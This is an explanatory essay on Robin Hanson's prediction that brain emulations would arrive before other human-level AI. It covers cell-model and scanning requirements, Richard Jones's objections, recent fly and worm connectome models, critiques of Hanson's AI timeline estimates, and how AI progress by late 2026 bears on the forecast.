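# Robin Hanson's forecast that brain emulations would precede other human-level AI, and his reply to the worry about brain-inspired AI

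## Brain emulation, brain-inspired AI and the dispute over which comes first

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to respond to sights, sounds and questions much as the original person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting mind an "em". Since 1994 he has explored the possibility that ems will arrive before any other machine with human-level abilities. In the *Introduction* to his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he guesses that the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale will be ems, and that they will arrive within roughly a century. Some critics expect AI that is not modelled on any one person's brain to arrive first. Others fear that research towards emulation would first produce a dangerous kind of brain-inspired AI.

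The order matters to Hanson's forecast because of the labour market. Hanson (1994) argues in *If Uploads Come First* that human intelligence stays valuable as long as no machine can match it, so a human mind running on a computer could earn wages, and investors would have good reason to pay for its creation. Much of that money would therefore disappear if cheap human-level AI were already on sale. In his 2016 book, Hanson accordingly assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, which leaves a substantial period of high demand for em labour.

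People who work on AI safety care about the order for a different reason: an em would start out with a human being's values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a strategy memo, describes two hopes based on this. Emulation might offer another path to very powerful AI, with aims closer to our own, or it might multiply the thinking of people whom others already trust. *Whole brain emulation*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a drawback. Ems may turn out less intelligent than other forms of AI. Somebody would then probably build those too, and the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

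### Three routes to a machine mind

Brain emulation means scanning a person's brain and running the resulting model. A firm that wanted a machine to play chess like a grandmaster could emulate a living grandmaster's brain. The machine would play in her style, and it would also remember her childhood and her worst defeats, because the copy includes the whole person.

The firm could instead write a program that searches through possible moves, or train a network on millions of games. Either would be de novo AI, meaning AI that people design, code or train without copying any particular brain. Today's large language models are also de novo AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles. A brain emulation would be closer to a working replica of one bird.

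Or the firm's engineers could learn from neuroscientists how the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, picks out patterns, and use that principle in an engine that analyzes the board. This is neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's working principles without copying any one person.

Emulation is fairly easy to distinguish from other AI, since a system either models a particular individual or does not, but the difference between de novo and neuromorphic AI is a matter of degree. Convolutional networks, long a standard tool for recognising images, took their arrangement of small local detectors partly from studies of the visual cortex. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero used such a network, yet few people would call it a brain-like machine. LessWrong's short reference entry *Neuromorphic AI* reserves the term for systems that copy most of their functionality from the human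 brain, whose builders may understand the brain only well enough to simulate it.

The same entry explains why some people rank this route as the least safe of the three. A neuromorphic system would lack an emulation's faithful copy of human values, and it would also lack the clean design that might let theorists prove something about how a de novo system will behave. But today's large trained networks don't have a clean design either, and nobody has general proofs about how they behave. This weakens the contrast with current de novo AI, but not the contrast with emulations.

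(Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computer hardware that mimics neurons, often to save energy, as in Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* That is a separate subject. A neuromorphic chip can run software with nothing brain-like about it, and brain-inspired software can run on ordinary chips.)

### What an emulation needs

In his conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) names three technologies that brain emulation requires. The first is fast, plentiful and highly parallel computers. The second is scanners that can record a brain in fine enough spatial and chemical detail to show where each type of cell is and which cells connect to which. The third is a model of every type of brain cell that describes how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

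The three fit together in a definite way. For each type of cell, the model amounts to two functions:

*new internal state* = F(*current state*, *incoming signals*)

*outgoing signals* = G(*current state*, *incoming signals*)

Neuroscientists would have to find F and G only once for each cell type, and could then use them for anyone's brain. Everything specific to a person comes from the scan, which records how many cells of each type the brain has, how they connect, and what state each one is in. The computer sets every cell to its recorded state, then repeatedly applies the two functions and delivers each cell's output to the cells it connects to. If the cell models and the scan are good enough, the emulation should turn the same inputs into roughly the same outputs as the original brain. If it also had real or virtual eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, people could talk to it and offer it a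 job.

There is no agreement on which parts of the brain a "good enough" model must include. Hanson's 1994 essay leaves open what the basic units are, and mentions synapses, single cells and clusters of cells. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he says the timing depends on how deep into the brain's structure the modellers have to go, because each further level means more to model and more computing to pay for. The Asimov Press article proposes, as a minimum, a wiring diagram of the neurons, together with certain non-neuronal cells and the systems that modulate the brain's activity.

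An emulation that falls slightly short could be useless as a worker. Hanson expected in 1994 that most such models would go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because the modellers had got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. He requires the model to reproduce the person's general behaviour but allows it to differ from the original in detail. When the book came out, he thought that none of the three technologies was ready but that all of them were likely to be within about a century.

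In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson uses an analogy with old software to explain why emulating a brain might be easier than designing a mind. Suppose someone has a useful program on an ageing computer and wants to run it on a new one. They could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new program based on that guess. Or they could write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the program runs as before without anyone having to work out what its code does.

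Hanson compares a person's mind to an old program and the brain's cells to the old computer it runs on. Designing AI is like guessing what the program does and rewriting it, while brain emulation is like writing an emulator for the old computer. An earlier version of the comparison appears in his 1994 essay, which says that one can "port" a program to a new platform without understanding it if one understands the language it was written in. For the brain, that language would be the signalling rules of its cells. The main question about Hanson's claim that copying does not require understanding is whether brains really separate into a language scientists can learn and a program they can ignore.

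### Hanson and his statements

Hanson has master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. He made his career as an economist at George Mason University and is known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Before economics, he spent nine years in computer research at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA. The jacket of *The Age of Em* describes all nine as research in artificial intelligence, while the moderator who introduced his 2012 talk divided them among AI, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing. The difference matters somewhat because Hanson cites these years as evidence. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he bases the premise that AI may be among the hardest of all design tasks on his impression from nine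 years in the field, and adds that many AI researchers disagree.

Hanson's essay "If Uploads Come First", dated 8 March 1994, appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. It already contains the cell models, the scan and the comparison with porting software, though Hanson then called the copies "uploads". The title is conditional, as is "If A.I. Is Hard", the heading of the section that sets out the premise, but Hanson added that the scenario seemed "rather likely" as scenarios go.

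In November 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate in blog posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The main subject was "foom", a fast, local rise in one AI's ability through self-improvement that leaves everyone else far behind, and which kind of machine mind would come first was a side issue. In a post of 18 November Hanson listed what the two men agreed on, including that both hand-coded AI and emulation were feasible and that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. He described their difference over the order as modest. He thought emulation more likely to succeed first, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. Their large difference was over the chance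 that a hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

Four days later Hanson described how an emulation industry might develop, with rival firms racing to cut the cost of what he then called "bots". In the comments he suggested the name "ems", which Yudkowsky took up. Shulman asked there whether emulated researchers could build a superhuman hand-coded AI within a month if they could do a century of study within hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human. If so, emulation might come first but hold the lead only briefly. In a general reply to his critics, Hanson said that the post assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other posts should address how likely such a world was.

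Hanson published *The Age of Em* in June 2016 and a longer paperback edition two years later. He is far more confident in his 2019 blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, than in the book.

### A scenario first, a forecast second

Most of the book is about what would happen if ems came first. Hanson asks what sort of society ems would live in, while other people who discuss emulation, he observes, usually ask whether it is possible, when it will come, or whether the copy would be conscious. He answers with standard results from physics, economics and other fields. Firms would make enormous numbers of copies of perhaps a thousand people, those best suited to em work. Wages would fall close to the cost of running an em. The economy might double every month or so, and ordinary humans would live on their investments.

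As a simplification, Hanson treats the ems in the book as close to black boxes. Their owners can copy them, stop them and run them faster or slower, but cannot redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks, because the brain's larger organisation is still not understood. Shallow knowledge of the brain is therefore part of the scenario as well as of Hanson's case for how emulation could succeed.

Hanson gives much less attention to how likely the scenario is. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, he presents the book as an expert account of what would follow if cheap ems were the next huge social change. He calls the likelihood of that an auxiliary topic, on which he claims less expertise. He told Horgan that the scenario may not happen, but that if the future deserves a hundred books, each scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves one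 of them, and that ems meet this standard. Showing that emulation will probably not come first would therefore refute Hanson's guess about the order, but not most of the book's reasoning about an em society.

In the 2019 post, Hanson changes his claim as well as his confidence in it. He argues that ems could stay competitive in many jobs alongside other kinds of capable software, and that his analysis would remain fairly relevant even if ems earned only a tenth of world income soon after they arrived. His new, much higher odds are for the claim that the book will prove a useful guide to some period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. That could be true even if other AI had arrived first and already did most of the mental work.

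### The spillover worry

Hanson's own lists of possible routes to human-level AI leave little room for brain-inspired AI. In the 2008 post, he names hand-coding and emulation. In the talk on the book, he names the slow accumulation of better software, the discovery of a grand theory of intelligence, and porting the brain. The spillover worry is about brain-inspired AI, which is on neither list. People working towards emulation might learn how parts of the brain work long before they could copy a person, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build powerful systems without any person's values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but solving 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes much progress at all is far more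 likely to end in that range.

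## Hanson's argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Hanson's comparison with porting old software works only if engineers can imitate the brain's cells while ignoring most of the physics inside them. He defends this idea most fully in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A more accessible version is "How To Not Die (Soon)", a post of January 2020 included in the online collection *Our Future*, where it forms part of a case for freezing one's brain at death. The argument has three premises:

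1. The brain is a signal processor, made of small parts that exchange signals.
2. The states that carry those signals are largely insulated from the rest of the cell's chemistry and physics.
3. The brain has a great many cells but few types of cell, and cells of the same type follow the same rule.

If all this is true, cell models and a scan are enough, and nobody needs a theory of how the whole brain thinks.

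Hanson's argument depends mainly on the premise that the brain's signals are insulated from its other physical variations. His main reason for believing this comes from engineering. Any physical device can vary in vastly more ways than the few that carry its signals. If those other variations leaked into the signals, the output would stop depending on the input in the way it should. Designers of electronics therefore put insulators between wires, and Hanson expects natural selection to have done something similar, though he allows an exception for devices that make good use of random noise. If he is right, a neuroscientist could "follow the wires", tracing signals from one part of the brain to the next and ignoring everything that isn't connected to them.

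The 2020 post also argues from evolutionary history that a model could leave out most of what goes on inside a brain cell. Single-celled organisms evolved for a very long time and became highly refined before large animals evolved as groups of such cells with small modifications. Most of the activity inside a brain cell would then be left over from that earlier life or would simply keep the cell alive.

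As evidence, Hanson points out that brains keep working after a blow to the head, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, even when the drugs interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. He also cites the 200,000 people with artificial ears, which engineers built without simulating every physical detail of a natural ear.

Artificial ears are weaker evidence than they seem, because they send signals to a living brain that can learn to make sense of them. An emulation would have no living brain to make up for the model's mistakes. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias raised a related doubt, that sensing may have an intended relation between input and output, but it is less clear that thinking does. The drug example also counts partly against Hanson's argument, since it shows that chemistry affects mood and judgement. Hanson would accept an emulation that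 performed like a worker on mild drugs, but his 1994 warning about copies going mad suggests that errors in modelling the chemistry could do far more harm.

### What has to be understood

The writer Tim Lee thought Hanson had changed his claim. In an interview, Hanson had seemed to say that one could scan the neurons and port them to a computer without knowing in any detail how the brain works. Now he wanted scientists to identify the brain's key signals and how each part transforms them, which Lee took to mean understanding the brain. Hanson answered that the only understanding required is a decent signal-processing model of each cell type. He said neuroscientists already had good models for some types and needed them for the rest.

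The MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, shows that people can copy something without understanding it. *The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 work on brain structure and AI, uses the chip as a warning to neuroscientists. Researchers with a complete map of its transistors applied the standard methods of neuroscience, such as disabling parts to see what stops working, and failed to recover what the chip computes. Yet enthusiasts had already turned photographs of the chip into a working simulation that could run its old games. To do this, they needed to know how a transistor behaves, but not how the games worked.

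But the chip's designers had made every transistor switch cleanly between on and off. Lee had originally objected that nobody designed the brain this way. He argued that a model of a natural system always leaves something out, and that small errors in each neuron would grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson replied that the weather, unlike the brain, does not process signals, so nothing has shaped it to keep small disturbances from spreading.

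### Jones's objection

The physicist Richard Jones develops the same doubt in more detail in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He agrees that the brain is a kind of computer and thinks scientists will probably map all the connections in a human brain within decades, but he rejects the insulation premise.

Jones contrasts the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two such chips are identical at the level of atoms, yet engineers can predict a chip's output exactly because they gave its circuit elements sharp thresholds that small physical differences do not affect. He argues that evolved brains have no such "digital abstraction layer". The signals passing through a brain continually change the strength of its synapses and even which cells connect.

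Proteins do this work by changing shape. They open channels in the cell's membrane, release transmitters at the synapse and strengthen or weaken connections to form memories. A single protein can act as a logic gate, because one chemical can turn on or off the protein's effect on another. An amoeba has no neurons and finds food using networks of such molecules. Neurons added fast, long-distance electrical signals to this older machinery, and Jones concludes that the basic unit of processing is still the molecule. A true simulation would therefore have to track molecules, which no foreseeable computer could do for a whole brain.

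He also questions the premise about cell types. The equations for a synapse contain numbers that differ between synapses and change with use. Without a molecular understanding of the neuron, he says, someone would have to measure those numbers at every synapse.

In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson argues that evolution does design things, and that its designs are full of separate modules with limited jobs, such as lungs, blood and muscle. He adds that engineers also make programmable chips whose circuits can change as they process information, and that randomness, which Jones considers essential to how molecules compute, is easy to imitate. As for the missing measurements, he says most people who expect emulation to work already assume that the scan will record a lot of chemistry. His main objection is that Jones's argument would apply equally to bones, lungs and hearts, which also consist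 of molecules, yet engineers have replaced or imitated many organs without modelling them molecule by molecule.

That last reply is only partly convincing. The molecules in a heart matter because together they pump blood, and a motor can pump blood instead. If Jones is right about synapses, the molecules there hold the memory itself. Hanson could still include some of them in his cell models as part of each cell's internal state. His plan could accommodate ten numbers per synapse, but many thousands might be too much for both the scanner and the computer. The two men therefore disagree about how many numbers it takes to describe a synapse, and Hanson admits in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that nobody knows how many signal dimensions the brain has.

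One experiment suggests that evolution does not always insulate a system's signals from stray physical effects. As another reader of Hanson's blog pointed out, the researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a programmable chip, and the resulting circuit relied on stray electrical effects that an engineer would have tried to remove. But Thompson's circuit evolved in a laboratory. Brains have to keep working through fevers, knocks and chance variations in growth, so selection may well have favoured sturdier designs in them.

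Researchers could test the insulation premise directly by recording a small animal's brain activity and then scanning the same brain for wiring and chemistry. They could build a series of models with increasing molecular detail and check how well each predicts the animal's behavior, including after they silence some of its neurons and after it learns something new. Hanson would be right if the predictions became good and stopped improving at a fairly simple level, while Jones would be right if they kept depending on further molecular detail.

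### Scans and recordings by 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recommend a programme much like this for worms, flies and young zebrafish. They think it is still unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. Nobody yet has all the data. The following figures, most of them from the 2025 report, show that researchers have mapped wiring much faster than they have learned to record activity.

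| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Activity of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons at once |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Up to about a million neurons |
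| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small samples from patients |

The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Most of the maps still lack the chemical detail that Hanson's plan requires, because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little about which receptors it contains. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that its fine structure is visible under an ordinary light microscope. Researchers can then label particular proteins with dyes.

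Recording is harder to scale up, because the animal has to stay alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only part of any large brain for the foreseeable future. Anyone modelling a human brain would therefore have to infer how its cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which the report calls an unsolved challenge. Hanson needs his cell models for this step.

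Computing power is less of an obstacle. Asimov Press reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. But the simulation was not a copy of a brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show individual cells.

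### Whether wiring alone predicts behaviour

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986. State of Brain Emulation 2025 (2025), the companion website to the 2025 report, responds to critics of emulation who ask why there is "still no convincing digital worm". Some models of the worm with simulated bodies now reproduce basic behaviours, but OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole animal, is unfinished. Max Schons, who led the report, blames a lack of data in his Asimov Press article. A crawling worm moves and twists so much that the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons. Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because measurements of how signals spread through the worm also differ from what its wiring would predict.

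The fly has given better results. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of the whole fly brain from its wiring and used it to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, building a network of 172,433 model neurons from the wiring of one female fly. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. The researchers kept all the settings of the Berkeley model, whose builders had adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, to make sugar trigger the feeding response.

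They then wrote down what would count as success and stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew. Seven passed. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed it. These responses disappeared when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections. Four other pathways failed, and the remaining four gave partial results or worked only with help. For instance, the fly's escape neuron did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in a real fly an electrical junction helps connect them, and the wiring diagram leaves such junctions out. Adding the connection by hand produced the response.

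Inside a simulated body, the network reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, against 18% for the shuffled version. However, a rule written by the researchers determined which side the odour was on and turned the fly. The network's main contribution to steering was a single number for how attractive the odour was. In one arena, the team removed the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, and the fly stopped finding the odour sources. When they set the attractiveness number by hand, it found all of them again. The pathway tests are better evidence that wiring produces behaviour, because they did not depend on the steering rule.

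The model also handled smells badly. Each odour activated 68% of the cells that encode smells for learning, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. Simulated flies learned to avoid an odour even when the punishment had come without it. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to make the flies learn the right association.

Such choices can change a study's conclusion, as Liu (2026) shows in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*. Modellers often adjust the unknown properties of cells until the real wiring works, then give shuffled wiring the same settings, which tends to favour the real wiring. Liu compared real and shuffled versions of one set of connections in the fly's mushroom body. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher on a memory test when each version had its own best settings, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent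 measurements. With the mix of active cells inferred from brain imaging, the model with real wiring failed to learn at all. Liu attributes this to a fault in the model, since real flies do learn. Other findings were the same under every method, including that the fly's sense of direction depends on its particular wiring.

Liu also describes a problem with judging models by behaviour alone. Two groups of models of the fly's visual system performed almost equally well on the task they were trained on, yet one type of neuron preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups. For Hanson's purposes, it might not matter which group was right if both always behaved alike, but an em would have to cope with years of untested situations, in which such internal differences could affect its behaviour.

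Models based on wiring alone have predicted some reflexes and simple responses in the fly, but they have not reproduced the full behaviour of any animal. Hanson never said they would, since he also asks for cell models and a chemical scan. Modellers have so far had to add an electrical junction, some background activity and a better value for the strength of a synapse. This gives Hanson some support, because all of these could go into a cell model without simulating molecules. But the tests mostly cover brief responses, in models without hormones or the other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Jones's objection is most serious for learning and for changes over days, and nobody has yet tested an emulation on those.

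### Costs and dates for a human brain

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later.

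Even his central estimate for a human brain depends on scanning becoming much cheaper. When he scales up his expected cost for a first mouse map, he gets about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram alone, which is more than his estimate for the entire emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if" and probably a few decades away. An Allen Institute scientist worked on the 2025 report, so this estimate is not fully independent.

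Hanson was more cautious in 2020, when he wrote that tracing the brain's signals might take a century or more and that artificial brains might come within a few centuries. His argument that copying is possible does not imply that it will happen soon.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in each. Such a model would not be an em, and because it would lack any one person's skills, it would need years of training before it could start work.

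## Hanson's argument that other AI would take much longer

Schons's central estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and Hanson has allowed that it could take a century or more. Ems will come first only if de novo AI takes even longer. Hanson gives three main reasons to expect this. AI researchers told him that their fields had come only a small part of the way to human ability. He believes that evolution organised the brain's software better than programmers organise theirs. He also thinks innovation comes mostly in small steps, so no single team is likely to discover the secret of intelligence.

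### What AI researchers told him

Hanson often asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years. Most said it had come about 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability. In 2012 he published an estimate based on such answers, and he used the same method in *The Age of Em*.

At a constant pace, a field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years in total, and one that covers 5% needs 400. Twenty of those years had already passed when the researchers answered, so 180 to 380 remained.

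The result depends heavily on the constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles every 20 years. A field that covered 10% in the first period would cover 20% in the second and 40% in the third, and would finish about nine years after that. If *p* is the share of the distance covered in the first 20 years, the whole journey takes

20 × log₂(1 + 1/*p*) years,

which is about 69 years for 10% and 88 years for 5%.

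| Progress in the first 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 68 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 |

At the doubling pace, counting from 2012, human-level AI would arrive between about 2061 and 2080, well within the century Hanson allowed for ems. Much slower growth would still bring it within a century of the survey. The pace would have to rise by about 2% a year if the researchers who said 5% were right, and by about 1% a year if the right answer was 10%.

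Hanson expects no such speed-up because, he argues, research progress usually rises much less than proportionately when funding rises. Even if that is true, it may not rule out AI within the century. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, growing nearly 5% a year. If spending on AI research only kept up with the economy, each 10% of extra spending would need to produce just 2 to 4% more progress for AI to arrive by then.

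### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander attacked this part of the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, which is otherwise full of praise. He thought Hanson demanded rigour from forecasts of other AI but not from forecasts of brain emulation. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers had put human-level AI less than 50 years away. Hanson knew about them but preferred what experts had told him in conversation. Yet as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would be possible, and relied on a few articles by enthusiastic futurists.

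Alexander also looked up the study Hanson cited on research funding, which related government spending on agricultural research to crop productivity. He saw little reason to apply the result to AI, and added that private research money usually has a much larger effect than public money.

Hanson explained why he prefers the informal survey in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019. He thinks people rely on simple theories when they answer abstract questions about the distant future, but remember the difficulties when they talk about work they know well. He cites an inconsistency in the published surveys. Researchers expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do almost everything, although the two dates should be close together.

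This is a fair reason to distrust the large surveys, but Hanson's own question has part of the same weakness. A researcher can remember what her field achieved in 20 years, but to express that as a percentage she must also guess how much work remains, which is as abstract as any question in the published surveys. Hanson also said that his method works only while a field stays in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. This condition began to fail around the time he published his estimate, as large neural networks replaced older methods in one subfield after another.

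Alexander's other argument is that people have generally built machines to do a job long before they understood how living things do it. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle fibres, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings. He expected the same of intelligence, particularly since AI programs were already beating chess grandmasters while researchers were struggling to emulate a worm.

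The comments on Hanson's 2019 post at Overcoming Bias include an answer to this. People used carrier pigeons for thousands of years before they had aeroplanes, and horses long before cars, without knowing how the animals worked. If emulation is more like harnessing a brain than designing an artificial one, history is weaker evidence against it. The comparison is weak in one respect, though, because the animals already existed, while emulation needs scanners and cell models that do not.

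Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, does not address any of these objections. He set aside the scenario's likelihood as outside his main expertise and discussed only how good an em civilisation would be. For example, he argued that competitive ems would still need breaks and have wandering minds, because these traits help people work well.

### Why brain software might be hard to match

Hanson gives his second reason in "How Does Brain Code Differ?", a January 2019 blog post. He treats the structures in a brain as a kind of code and asks how it differs from the code that people write. His answer draws on two principles of programming, abstraction and modularity. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces of code with fewer, more general ones. Modularity means limiting how much the parts depend on each other, so that a change in one part does not force changes everywhere else.

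A programmer with a new task can start with a blank file, because computer memory is cheap. She keeps the new code fairly separate from the old and puts limited effort into organising it. As she and others adapt the program to new conditions, it becomes fragile and hard to change, which Hanson calls "rot". Eventually somebody writes a replacement from scratch.

Brains take up space and use a lot of energy, and evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so adding a new ability meant growing more brain, deleting something old or organising what was there more efficiently. Hanson thinks this long, resource-intensive search produced code that is less modular than the software people write, but much better integrated and more abstract. He thinks this explains why brains are so general and why the evolved systems we learn with show little sign of rot.

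He concludes that for a long time it would take unrealistically large investments to make artificial software as good as brains at what brains do best. He expects ordinary software to handle narrow tasks that change quickly, while brains, and later ems, handle broad tasks that involve many others, such as the work of senior managers.

The argument is plausible for programs that people write line by line, but today's leading AI systems are not made that way. Developers choose a network's size and then adjust its billions of internal numbers until it does well on an enormous range of examples. The network has limited room, so it too has to find general patterns instead of storing a separate rule for every case. The resulting system is large, tangled and hard to divide into useful parts, which is close to Hanson's description of a brain. His post mentions code produced by statistical analysis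 of large datasets, but only as a small part of the software of the time.

As a test of his account, Hanson predicted that code written by other code would be even more modular, worse organised and quicker to rot than code written by humans. As of 2019, he had not found data on this. Language models now write a great deal of software, so researchers could compare how long their programs and human programs last before they need rewriting. If the language models' programs needed rewriting sooner, that would support his account of written software, but it would not show that the models themselves have the same weaknesses.

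### Small steps and large ones

Hanson's third reason goes back to his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. A foom is easiest to imagine if intelligence depends on a few powerful ideas, because one team could then find the last of them and leap ahead. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them useful only for particular kinds of problems. If so, progress should come from thousands of small improvements made by many people.

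In the AI Impacts interview, he supports this with evidence from other kinds of innovation. Citations to academic papers are distributed in much the same way in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was a large step, but says that computer science had produced steps of that size for 70 years. The human brain has much the same architecture as a chimpanzee's. Hanson thinks modest improvements in watching, copying and communicating were enough to let humans accumulate culture, and that culture accounts for the rest of the difference. He says that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains could change his mind.

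The arrival of human-level AI is easier to predict if it depends on many small advances than if it depends on one great discovery. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year, or 14% over 30 years. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the wait will probably be close to the average, and the chance of AI within 30 years is almost nil. Hanson can therefore be confident that human-level AI won't arrive soon while admitting that he doesn't know when it will.

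But small steps can follow one another quickly. A reader commenting on the 2019 post said that Hanson had chosen the wrong opponent, because the main rival to his em scenario was ordinary, steady progress in machine intelligence, not a genius with a secret program. That seems right. Evidence that innovation is rarely lumpy makes a foom less likely, but it is little help in estimating whether gradual progress will take 30 years or 300.

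Events since then have partly supported Hanson's view. No single team has left the others far behind. By about 2025, a reader of Overcoming Bias could describe OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI as scrambling to have the best model of the week. But these companies trained general-purpose models that can translate, write programs and prove theorems, rather than building a separate tool for each kind of mental work, and progress has been far faster than his survey implied.

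### The 2019 revision

Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* that if his key assumptions held, he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations. Without that condition, he expected at least 5%, as he quoted the book in 2019. Alexander quoted the second figure as 10% in his 2016 review. Hanson may have changed it between the first edition and the 2018 paperback.

In the 2019 post, Hanson raised the unconditional figure to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. One reader asked what had happened in three years to take him from 5% to 80%. A reply, apparently from Hanson, told the reader to take him at his word about the post's theoretical arguments. These were the arguments about brain software and small steps, plus a new one about how technologies replace each other.

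Some technologies, such as asphalt roads, replace older ones almost completely, but others leave the old technology in wide use, as cars and trains did with walking. Hanson thinks an old technology lasts longer when it competes with the new one across a wide range of conditions and both come in many varieties. Mental work is extremely varied, and so are minds and software. Software has one great advantage in all of this work, which is that computers keep getting faster while brains do not. Ems would remove this advantage because they would run on the same computers, so Hanson expects them to take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to software.

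The 80% is the probability that the book will be a useful guide to some period after ems become cheap, which could happen even if de novo AI arrived first. Hanson proposed a bet on this in which the period must come within a set number of doublings of the economy, and ems must earn more than an agreed share of world income during it.

The 80% is therefore not the chance that ems come first. Fast progress in AI can make the new claim less plausible, but can't refute it before ems exist. By the time ems arrive, competing AI may have improved for decades, partly through research done by AI. For Hanson's claim to hold, a copied human mind must still be the cheapest worker in a large class of jobs.

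### The forecast and AI in late 2026

Hanson's original claim about the order is easier to test. At the constant pace in his survey, a typical AI subfield should have covered only another 3.5 to 7% of the distance to human ability between 2012 and 2026. That is very hard to reconcile with what AI can now do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

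The pace has also risen. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, but even a doubling of the pace every 20 years would have been enough to upset Hanson's forecast.

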